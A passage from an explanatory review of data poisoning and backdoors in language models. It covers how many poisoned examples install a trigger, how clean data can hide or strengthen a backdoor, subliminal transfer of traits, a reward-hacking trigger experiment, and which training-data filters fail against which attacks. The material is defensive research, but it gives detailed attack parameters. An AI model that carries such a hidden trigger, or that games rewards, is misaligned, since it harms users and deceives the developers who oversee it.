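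No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. Pallakonda and colleagues concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. As evidence, they grouped the runs by share and found no steady trend:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs | Backdoor installed | Success among runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 18 | 0 | 0% |
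| 15–25% | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| 25–35% | 48 | 22 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 17 | 6 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 25 | 12 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 | 4 | 100% |

This table is weak evidence for their conclusion. Success rises with the share except for one dip, from 46% to 35%, and chance could easily produce a dip of that size in a group of 17 runs. A larger share also tends to mean more poisoned examples, so the grouping can't separate their effects.

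The minimum of 750 is better evidence. With the smallest clean dataset, 750 poisoned examples made up 49% of the data, yet runs with fewer than that still failed, so a large share is not enough on its own. It is harder to say whether a large number is enough, because the clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the Llama experiments. Every successful run had at least 750 poisoned examples and at most 3,181 clean ones, so the poison always made up at least 19% of the data. These runs don't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would work among 100,000 clean ones.

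Near the boundary, the outcome often depended on the random seed, which controls things like the order of the examples. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their seed, yet their success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. All four ended with a training loss between 0.274 and 0.281, so the developer could not have told from the loss which runs had acquired the backdoor.

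The threshold is also uncertain because results vary with the random seed. Pallakonda and colleagues used four seeds for each combination near the boundary. If two of four runs succeed, the true chance of success could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so they did not estimate it for individual combinations. The lowest number of examples at which any run succeeded was 750, and an attacker who wanted reliable success would need more.

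### Too much poison

In *SilentCall*, whether the backdoor stayed inactive without the trigger depended on the number of clean examples. The table covers only the 63 runs that installed the backdoor:

| Clean examples | Runs with the backdoor | Runs active on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger | Median activation without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 795 | 11 | 0 | 94% |
| 1,193 | 10 | 1 | 86% |
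| 1,591 | 7 | 3 | 13% |
| 1,988 | 7 | 6 | 0.5% |
| 2,386 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 3,181 | 23 | 23 | 0.3% |

Whether a backdoor stays hidden seems to depend on whether poisoned examples outnumber clean ones. When they did not, 31 of 36 models performed the planted action on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. The clean examples show the model what to do when the trigger is absent, so the attacker needs them to keep the backdoor hidden. If there are too few, the model learns the planted action as its normal behaviour, and the owner can discover it without knowing the trigger.

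An attacker who can add only a few examples to someone else's dataset would never make poisoned examples the majority. The limit applies to people who assemble the whole dataset, and they can add clean examples as easily as poisoned ones. The problem could not arise in this form in the Llama experiments, because every poisoned example had a matching refusal.

### The ten-example demonstration

In July 2026, Digital Trends reported that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for the security company Semgrep, had planted a backdoor in an open-weight model with only ten poisoned examples. She first fine-tuned a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions, even when the user told it not to. In the second experiment, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than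 $100.

The news coverage relies on an article in The Register, a technology news site. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара*, a Bulgarian report that also draws on that article, quotes Paxton-Fear's announcement of the backdoor on social media. This is weak evidence for a threshold. Digital Trends does not name the model or give a success rate, the number of clean examples or the number of passes through the data. It also does not compare the model with the original, which matters because language models sometimes write insecure code without any poisoning. It is unclear whether the flaw appeared only with a trigger. If the model always wrote flawed code, producing that behaviour with ten examples was easier than planting a backdoor would have been.

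The claim is still plausible. Paxton-Fear ran the fine-tuning herself, so she could choose the learning rate and show the model each example many times. *PoisonForge* also shows that ten examples can change a model's behaviour, at least when the behaviour is simple. The demonstration supports the view that someone who publishes a model can poison it with few examples, but gives little evidence about whether an outsider could do so by getting ten examples into a company's large fine-tuning dataset.

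### Larger models and larger doses

Digital Trends also reported that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after fine-tuning 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on poisoned data. Souly and colleagues consider their results consistent with this. The same number of poisoned records worked at every model size, so they argue that if the extra clean data used to train larger models weakens the poison a little, those models must learn from the poison a little more readily.

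*PoisonBench* (2024), which covers preference training, found that larger models were not inherently more resistant to poisoning, though this does not mean they are more vulnerable. The effect of the poison grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoning rate, so going from 1% to 2% adds about as much effect as going from 2% to 4%, and there is no sharp threshold below which the attacker achieves nothing. In the SFT experiments, by contrast, the success rate stayed near zero for the smallest numbers of poisoned examples and then climbed steeply.

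Later evidence doesn't settle how model size affects poisoning. In the pretraining studies, larger models kept more of an agent backdoor after post-training, but less of a planted preference for one company. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than the Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but it also went through an unknown fine-tuning process, which could explain the difference. Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, and both learned the backdoor almost perfectly from the full set of poisoned examples. They tested how few examples were enough only on the smaller model, so their results don't show which model needs fewer.

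### From ten examples to a thousand

The fine-tuning results differ by a factor of about a hundred:

| Source | Planted behaviour | Passes through the data | Success means | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Trends | vulnerable code | not reported | "reliably" | 10 |
| Souly and colleagues, Llama | answering harmful requests | 1 | 80% (from the formula) | 30–34 |
| Souly and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | switching to German | 1 | 80% | 50–90 |
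| Pallakonda and colleagues | additional action by an agent | 2 | 90% | 750 at least, often 1,000 or more |

The behaviour probably explains much of this. Llama can already answer harmful requests, and its safety training only makes it decline to. GPT-3.5-turbo can already write German. In both cases, the poison only has to change when the model does something it can already do. The agent in *SilentCall* never took the attacker's action before it was poisoned, so it had to learn both the action and when to take it. Its trigger was also harder to recognise, because clean examples contained the same detail with a different value, whereas the trigger in the Llama experiments was a phrase that would almost never appear in ordinary text.

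The learning rate and the number of passes matter as well. The odd word from the ridge regression example shows how. Ignore the penalty, and suppose that each time training reaches a poisoned record, the word's weight w moves a fraction η of the remaining distance from its current value to 1. After t such steps,

w = 1 − (1 − η)^t

The weight takes 80 steps to reach 0.8 if η is 0.02, and 20 steps if η is 0.08. Steps can reuse the same records, so eight records seen ten times have the same effect as 80 records seen once.

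The learning rate has a smaller effect than this formula suggests. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate setting for GPT-3.5-turbo from 1 to 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20, not to about six as the formula would predict. Llama also needed fewer poisoned examples at higher learning rates.

Repeated passes could explain the ten-example demonstration. If the model trained on each example ten times, it processed poisoned examples 100 times in total, slightly more than GPT-3.5-turbo did when it learned to switch to German. Ten varied examples would probably teach a model more than one example repeated ten times, but repetition also gives it more chances to learn. Repeated passes can't explain the high threshold in *SilentCall*, however, because its models trained on each poisoned example twice, while the models in the Llama experiments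 trained on each one only once.

Batch size may explain some of the difference between the two experiments. A *SilentCall* run on 3,181 examples took 200 steps for its two passes, which implies batches of 32. With 1,000 poisoned examples, an average batch contained 8 to 18 of them, depending on the amount of clean data, and the whole run took only about 110 to 260 steps. In the German test on GPT-3.5-turbo, each batch contained a single example, so 50 to 90 poisoned examples meant 50 to 90 steps on poisoned data. The experiments therefore differ more than tenfold in poisoned examples but at most about fivefold in steps on poisoned data.

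This fits the suggestion from the pretraining experiments that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data. But the number of steps can't be the only measure either, because Pythia learned to switch to German from four fully poisoned batches containing over 4,000 records, while GPT-3.5-turbo learned the same behaviour with 50 to 90 records.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what counts as success. For Llama, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% increases the number needed from 17 to 30 in a dataset of 1,000. One of the four *SilentCall* runs with 2,000 poisoned examples counts as a failure because its backdoor worked on 88.6% of triggered prompts, short of the required 90%. Even the run that reached 23.1% would be enough for an attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once.

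## When clean data strengthens the poison

In the experiments so far, adding clean data usually weakened an attack or made little difference to it, though it could also stop a backdoor from activating without its trigger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned records that have almost no effect alone but plant a backdoor once clean records are added. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose practitioners claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger. Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a language model acquires a trait from data unrelated to it.

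### Traits that pass through number lists

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. Cloud and colleagues discovered that the student can acquire the teacher's traits along with the task. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

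1. They instructed a teacher to love a certain animal or person.
2. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer in the wrong format.
3. They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of these lists. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction.
4. They asked the student for its favourite, and compared its answers with those of a second student trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction.

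In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, the student named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the second student. The lists gave almost no sign of this. A classifier trained to tell lists written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The effect varied widely. Some animals became less popular after training, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect.

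*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the network's internal state. The teacher's instruction shifts that state in a roughly constant direction, and training on the teacher's lists gives the student a similar shift. The gradients have a small but consistent component in that direction, which adds up over many training steps. The trait does not pass between unrelated models because they represent concepts differently.

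The signal in subliminal learning is weak. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. But filtering the content does not reliably remove the signal. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), two of five traits still passed strongly through paraphrased text after strict content filtering. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can also transfer a backdoor, although the result is sensitive to the set-up.

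### The same 5,000 lists with and without clean data

Clarke and colleagues instructed Qwen3-8B, a newer open model, to answer only in German. They then had it continue 5,000 number lists in response to requests that mentioned one first name, the trigger. These lists were the poison, although they contained only numbers. The same model without the instruction wrote clean lists in response to requests with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked the copies everyday questions.

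A student trained on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question included the trigger name, and never if it included another name or none. Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test with 15,000 poisoned lists.

A larger dataset also means more training steps, so Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen on only the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture. The model still gave no German answers. With 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4.0% of answers were in German. The effect did not require repetition either, since students trained once on each of 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists gave 84.0% of their answers in German.

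They also kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and fell back to 0% when every list was poisoned. In a second set of runs, the peak was 46.0%, at 35% poison, so the peak's height and position are uncertain. A developer who tested the poisoned lists by training a model on them alone would have found nothing wrong.

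### The task or the trigger

An experiment with MNIST digits shows that a model can learn something other than the backdoor from poisoned data. Clarke and colleagues took a small network that already recognised the digits and fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images. Each showed a digit from 0 to 4 with a white square in one corner and was labelled as a 7. The training data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9.

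The network learned to label the digits 0 to 4 as 7, and did so for 83.5% of them even without the square. It gave that label to only 9.8% of marked images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the square. Among training images of 0 to 4, only the square now predicted the label 7, and the rate for marked images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 rose to 60.5%. The network labelled at most 0.3% of unmarked test images as 7.

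More training cannot explain this rise, because every run took 1,500 steps. Each poisoned image appeared less often in the larger dataset, about 8 times instead of 38. Adding 9,000 more images of the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

In the German experiment, the task of continuing a number list corresponds to the digit. Every poisoned record contains both the task and the trigger name, so a model could attribute the German trait to either. Clarke and colleagues describe this choice with ridge regression. Let t be the part of the trait that the model attributes to the task and L the part it attributes to the trigger, with the whole trait equal to 1. On average, the solution is the pair of values that minimises

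n_p(1 − t − L)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·L²

The first term comes from the n_p poisoned records, which push t + L towards 1. The second comes from the n_c clean records, which contain the task without the trait and so push t towards 0. The number q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are penalties that keep the model close to its original state. The task is a much stronger feature than a single name, so the model can produce the trait with a smaller weight on the task, and a is therefore much smaller than c. The solution for L is

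L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

The term c/n_p is small if there are enough poisoned records to overcome the penalty on the trigger. The term c/(a + q·n_c) compares the resistance to using the trigger with the resistance to using the task. Clean data make the task harder to use, which reduces this term and increases L. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. For 5,000 poisoned records and q = 1, it gives:

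| Clean records | c/n_p | c/(a + q·n_c) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the model assigns about 96% of the trait to the task. Everyday questions include the trigger name but no number lists, so the model answers them in English. With unlimited clean data, L approaches n_p/(n_p + c), the formula for the odd word's weight in the earlier ridge regression example, with c in place of λ. Clean data can remove the competing explanation, but the attacker still needs enough poison to overcome the penalty on the trigger.

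Measurements inside two Qwen students support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had shifted each student's internal state in the direction associated with German. A student trained only on 100,000 poisoned lists shifted by 100 units on questions with the trigger name and 51 on questions with other names. A student trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists shifted by 600 units with the trigger name and about 30 with other names.

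The formula also predicts a peak when the total number of records is fixed, at a poisoned share of √q/(1 + √q). That share is one half for q = 1, while the observed peaks at 30 and 35% correspond to a q of about 0.2 to 0.3. But Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, and the formula explains the shape of the curves but not their height, because it does not convert L into a percentage of German answers.

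### Archaic birds and reward hacking

The effect also occurs without a teacher. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on outdated bird names made it answer other questions like someone from the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues used 208 such names from Audubon's *Birds of America* as poison and put the trigger name in the poisoned requests. The clean requests contained other names, and their answers were bird names from the same book that are still in use. With 600 poisoned records alone, at most 10.0% of answers to general questions showed the 19th-century persona. Adding 20,000 clean records raised the share to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3% in Gemma.

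To control for training length, the researchers trained Gemma on only 100 poisoned records but kept the total number of records and steps the same. The persona appeared in 7.7% of answers. Long training on mostly clean records is therefore not enough to cause the effect, but this test does not show what equally long training on the 600 poisoned records alone would do. The tests with 5,000 total records are more informative because every run was the same length. Qwen showed the persona in 39 to 61% of answers when 2 to 15% of the records were poisoned, and in at most 4.9% when all of them were.

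The percentages for birds are probably too high, because a language model judged the answers leniently. The main rater manually checked 220 Gemma answers that the judging model had counted as 19th-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5%.

Another experiment used reward hacking, in which a model games the measure used to score its work. Some developers use inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction that explicitly asks for such behaviour to training examples, hoping that the model will then show it only when asked. Clarke and colleagues used one of these instructions as the trigger. The clean records contained the original model's answers to similar tasks under an ordinary instruction.

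All the training sets had 970 records, and all the runs had the same number of steps. After training on poison alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers, such as dangerous advice, to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the trigger instruction, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With 194 poisoned and 776 clean records, the rate was 15.7% under the trigger instruction and 4.5% under the ordinary one. This effect is smaller than the others, and each figure comes from the best of five checkpoints, which inflates it slightly.

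### Which records the effect needs

The poisoned records must share a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all records in the German experiment, German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tested, including some where the rate had been above 90%.

Clean data also help the attack more if they resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced all the clean number lists, 0% of answers were in German. In the reward-hacking experiment, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time with the original clean records, 9.7% with general instructions, and 6.0% with maths problems. Smaller differences in resemblance also mattered in the bird experiment. With 4% poison, Qwen showed the persona in 60% of answers when the clean records gave the modern names of the poisoned species, and in about 40% when they used other lists of bird names.

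No amount of clean data worked without enough poison. With 100,000 clean lists, the average rates of German answers from Qwen at the end of training were:

| Poisoned lists | German answers with the trigger |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

Five hundred is not a reliable threshold. In five other runs with the same numbers of lists and the same batch size, the best rate was 30% in one run, 6% in another and 0% in the remaining three.

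The 500 poisoned lists also became less effective when clean data made them too rare. With 50,000 clean lists, a batch of 128 contained an average of 1.27 poisoned lists, and the best rate was 16%. With 200,000 clean lists, the average fell to 0.32 and the best rate to at most 2%. Dilution weakened the attack less when there were more poisoned lists. With 1,500 of them, the best rates still ranged from 42% to 62% with 400,000 clean lists, or about one poisoned list for every two batches.

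With 500 poisoned lists, the attack failed when batches were smaller. Clarke and colleagues observed no German answers with batches of 16, 32 or 64, while two of three runs with batches of 256 gave more than 20% German answers. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Souly and colleagues that a model needs a certain number of steps on poisoned data, because smaller batches spread the poisoned lists over more steps. About 4,800 steps would include a poisoned list with batches of 16, compared with about 2,800 with batches of 256.

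### What the formula leaves unexplained

The regression formula has no batches, so it cannot account for these results. Without clean data, it also limits L to about 0.03, however much poison there is. Yet Gemma learned the German backdoor from poison alone when there was enough of it. Its best rates averaged 26% with 50,000 poisoned lists and 100% with 200,000. Qwen also learned from 30,000 poisoned lists alone, at rates of 28 to 70%, when the researchers added the trigger name to the requests after the teacher had written the lists.

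According to the formula, adding more of both kinds of record should always strengthen the backdoor. In an experiment with a misaligned teacher, however, training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists led to misaligned answers 70% of the time, while training on 150,000 of each led to them only 26% of the time.

The choice of optimiser also matters. Most current training programs use an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. With plain gradient descent instead, Gemma never answered in German. Blank and colleagues had found the same for subliminal learning. They explained that without adaptive step sizes, a few parameters with very large gradients dominate the updates and outweigh the small, consistent signal.

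Almost all of these experiments on language models used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the network instead of changing all its parameters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the transfer of preferences disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. But when Clarke and colleagues trained all the parameters of nine Gemma students, every student learned their German backdoor, although six later lost it completely. They have not tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, so it is unclear whether the effect would occur there.

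### When clean data dilute the poison

Clean data can also weaken subliminal learning. According to Clarke and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found in 2025 that a trait almost stopped passing to the student when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without the trait. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* likewise describes an attack whose success depends on the share of poisoned records rather than their number.

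The difference probably depends on what distinguishes poisoned records from clean ones. Ordinary subliminal learning has no trigger, so the clean lists share the task and format of the poisoned ones and counteract whatever the student has associated with that task and format. If the regression model has no trigger, the share of the trait attributed to the task is n_p/(n_p + a + q·n_c), which can only fall as clean data increase. But with a quarter of the data clean, it falls by only about a quarter, so the formula alone does not predict the near-disappearance that Schrodi and colleagues observed.

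The formula also assumes that everyday questions have nothing in common with the training task. If that were strictly true, subliminal learning without a trigger could not show up in conversation. Nief and colleagues found that a shared standing instruction may link the two. Their student model named wolves in 50.4% of answers when given the same instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The instruction acted somewhat like a trigger, but clean training records can contain it too.

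Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice and found that clean data could remove the resulting misalignment or confine it to prompts with a trigger. Without a trigger or clean data, 19 to 25% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned. Adding 30,000 clean general instructions reduced this to 3 to 6%, about the same as in the original model. When the poisoned examples also had a trigger, an instruction to be malicious, the model gave misaligned answers 49 to 54% of the time with that instruction and 3 to 5% without it. Further tests showed that the poison alone could produce the behaviour, so here the clean data mainly limited when it appeared.

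### False answers that a model can predict

A trigger lets the model predict from the input when the attacker's answer will follow. Krestnikov tested the importance of this predictability more directly by changing how training data paired maths problems with wrong answers. A generator could produce about 17 wrong answers to each problem. In one version, it picked one at random. In another, a single digit in the problem determined the choice, and the models could learn this rule. In a third, the sum of all the numbers in the problem determined the choice, but no model learned the rule.

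On Krestnikov's measure, 50% means no preference for correct solutions. Models with 474 million parameters scored 54.9% with random errors, 43.4% with the learnable rule and 54.8% with the unlearnable rule. Errors that followed a fixed rule had the same effect as random ones if the model could not learn it. The pattern also held in models with 3.08 billion parameters.

The models may have scored below 50% because they became less confident in the arithmetic, rather than because they adopted the false rule. They still gave the correct solution more probability than the specific wrong answer that the rule selected.

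Consistent errors also affected the answers that models wrote themselves. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of test problems after training with random errors, but only 35.5% after training with a single false rule for each type of problem. In another test, Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs by a fixed scheme in which France, for example, always became Japan. After training on equal numbers of original and altered paragraphs, models preferred the original version of new paragraphs 46 to 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

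## Filtering training text when a fixed number of records is enough

If an attack needs a certain number of poisoned records, a filter doesn't have to find them all. It only has to leave too few for the attack to work. In the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents never planted the backdoor and 250 always did. Suppose that an attack works with more than 100 documents and that the attacker plants M of them. A filter with recall R misses (1 − R)M, so it stops the attack if

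R ≥ 1 − 100/M

Against 250 documents, a recall of 60% is enough. Against 1,000, the filter needs 90%, and against 10,000 it needs 99%.

A filter with 99% recall forces an attacker to plant a hundred times as many documents. In a dataset of 260 million documents, that raises the number from 260,000 to 26 million if the attack needs 0.1% of the dataset, but only from 100 to 10,000 if it needs 100 documents. Even 10,000 could deter some attackers, because at the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, getting 10,000 comments into a dataset would mean targeting about 7.7 million pages.

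### False alarms

The largest model in the pretraining experiments trained on 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. A filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 260,000 clean documents. Even if it also caught all 250 poisoned ones, fewer than one in a thousand flagged documents would be poisoned. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

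This matters little if the developer deletes whatever the filter flags, because that removes only 0.1% of the data. But if people have to check the flagged documents, 260,000 of them would take one person more than two years of full-time work at one document a minute. A flag is also very weak evidence that anyone has attacked the dataset.

Developers already delete far more than this to improve quality. Graf and colleagues followed pages with planted comments through the filters for Dolma 3. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Only 5.5% passed all three stages, a recall of 94.5% against the poison. The filters removed most of the poison because they removed most pages with comments. They also removed 92.8% of similar pages with their original comments, which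 is the false positive rate on such pages.

### A few dozen recordings are enough

*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), a study of spoken commands, shows most clearly the effect of the poison that a filter misses. The study used 85,511 one-second recordings, mostly of single words. The attacker mixed a quiet clap into about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and labelled them "left". A classifier trained on the poisoned dataset labelled 99.75% of such words as "left" when the clap was present.

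Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on the recordings without their labels, so that false labels cannot affect how it represents them.
2. Sort the representations into 1,000 clusters.
3. In each cluster, remove every recording whose label differs from the most common one.
4. Use the remaining recordings to find a representation that separates the labels better, then cluster and filter again.

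The filter removed more than 98% of the poison in nine of 11 attacks. It never removed more than 8% of the clean recordings. The table shows five of the attacks. The third column is calculated from the 5,407 poisoned recordings in the main attack.

| Trigger | Poison removed | Poisoned recordings left | Attack success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet clap | 99.72% | 15 | 0.25% |
| Quiet clap, different false label | 99.80% | 11 | 7.6% |
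| Music | 98.61% | 75 | 20.8% |
| Dog's bark | 97.56% | 132 | 22.1% |
| Loud clap | 0.02% | 5,406 | 99.5% |

Thebaud and colleagues also simulated filters that left a fixed number of poisoned recordings in the training data. A few dozen were enough to raise the attack success rate sharply, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 95%. A filter that caught 98% of the poisoned recordings would have left 108.

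The filter probably missed the loud clap because the clap dominated the representations. Recordings with the clap would then have formed their own clusters, in which the false label was the most common. The poisoned records looked normal because they agreed with each other, as with the outlier filters for spam.

Li and colleagues also found, in image-text data, that a filter can remove most of the poison without stopping the attack. Their filter, TraceGuard, looks for signs that a group of records could push a model in the same direction, such as a phrase that recurs beside unrelated images. Across 19 attacks, it removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean records, and it reduced the attack's success rate to 1% or less in 13 cases. In one of the other six, it removed 91% of the poison, but the success rate rose from 93% to 94%. In a separate test of that attack, removing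 all the poison reduced the rate to 1.6%.

Average recall can also hide complete failures. TraceGuard caught every poisoned record in the main test of an attack called BadCLIP++, but it missed the poison at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%. It also removed 5 to 10% of the records in datasets that contained no poison, and 20% in one that combined several sources.

### Four filters for crowdsourced examples

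Researchers often combine a filter's two kinds of error in one number. Precision is the share of flagged records that are poisoned, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. In a dataset where 2% of records are poisoned, a filter that flags every record has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.02 and an F1 of about 0.04. Accuracy would be misleading here, because a filter that flags nothing classifies 98% of the records correctly.

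Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attack on a developer who fine-tunes a model on conversations contributed by users. The attacker contributes examples that make the model more likely to reproduce other users' questions. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean mathematics examples and tested four filters. Three were text anomaly detectors (CVDD, DATE and SIK), each of which flagged the 2% of examples it scored as most unusual. The fourth was a language model that judged the quality and safety of every example. The table gives the best result for each filter.

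| Filter | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | answers | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| DATE | instructions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| SIK | answers | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

CVDD found about 38 of the poisoned examples and also flagged about 65 clean ones. It would have left about 60 poisoned examples in the dataset, and the attack had already worked with 50. With those 50, the share of other users' questions that one model reproduced almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8%. The language-model judge did no better than chance, since 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 1.9% of the whole dataset.

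DATE's recall is less impressive than it looks. The detectors ran on text with duplicates removed, and DATE's scores fit the 2% limit only if about five distinct poisoned instructions remained, of which DATE found two. If so, counting repeated instructions before removing duplicates might have worked better than any of the four filters.

### A filter that caught everything

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, had much more success with fine-tuning data by examining gradients. For each example, their filter calculates the gradient for the network's last layer, which is a matrix, and finds its 16 largest singular values. These measure the strength of the gradient along separate directions. Dividing each by their sum gives shares p₁ to p₁₆, and the example's score is

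H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies along one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues observed that poisoned examples score higher. They suggest that a clean example mostly strengthens what the model already does, while a poisoned one also has to create the link between trigger and response. The filter looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores and removes the examples that score above the low point between them.

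One study tested a filter against four attacks on each of four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 50 to 99.5% of the time. The filter caught every poisoned example in all 16 cases, and no attack worked after fine-tuning on the remaining data. On one dataset, the filter's F1 was only 70 to 73%, which implies that it also removed about 8 to 10% of the clean examples.

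These attacks had large budgets, and all of them added the same misleading text to the model's answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the filter works at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. But with only a few poisoned examples, there may be no second peak, in which case the filter uses a fixed cut-off instead.

### Eleven defences against Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) claim in *Phantom Transfer* that even a developer who knows exactly how their poison entered the dataset cannot filter it out. The attack adapts subliminal learning to ordinary instruction data. Short answers to everyday questions carry a preference for a person, country or religion without mentioning it. Unlike in the original subliminal learning effect, the preference also passes between unrelated models, for example from answers written by Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

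To measure success, the researchers asked each model 50 versions of a question about its favourite and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean answers almost never named it. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after each of the 11 defences. An "informed" defence used detailed knowledge of the attack or examples of its data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
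|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Unusual word frequencies, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model judge | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
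| Spectral filter | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the poison, informed | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Random removal is a control, which leaves ten defences. Only the classifier stopped an attack completely, and it did so for just one of the four targets. Compared with random removal, paraphrasing more than halved the attack's success rate for three of the four targets, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call it marginal. Smaller differences in the table mean little because each result is based on 50 questions.

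The word-frequency filter and the language-model judge both caught every example of a conventional backdoor, with false positive rates of 0% and 6%. But neither caught more than 5.8% of the poison in the Phantom Transfer data.

However, every example in these datasets was poisoned, so removing some would still leave only poisoned examples. The spectral filter and similar methods look for a minority of records that differ from the clean ones, and these datasets had no clean records. The datasets were a fairer test of the judge, which compared each example with a description of the attack. But the researchers had used the same judging model to screen the data while preparing it, which partly explains the judge's low recall.

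A version with a trigger is a better test of filtering because only 25,000 of its 50,000 examples were poisoned, though that is still a very large budget. Informed judging and paraphrasing failed to stop this version too. The effect also depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Adding clean data should therefore weaken the attack, so the attack is more useful to someone who supplies a whole dataset than to an outsider who slips in a few hundred records.

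Success also varied with the questions and the target. With 5,000 answers to the most open-ended questions, the model named the target more than half the time, but with 5,000 answers to moderately open questions, it did so less than 20% of the time. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma 4 named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

### Duplicates and sources

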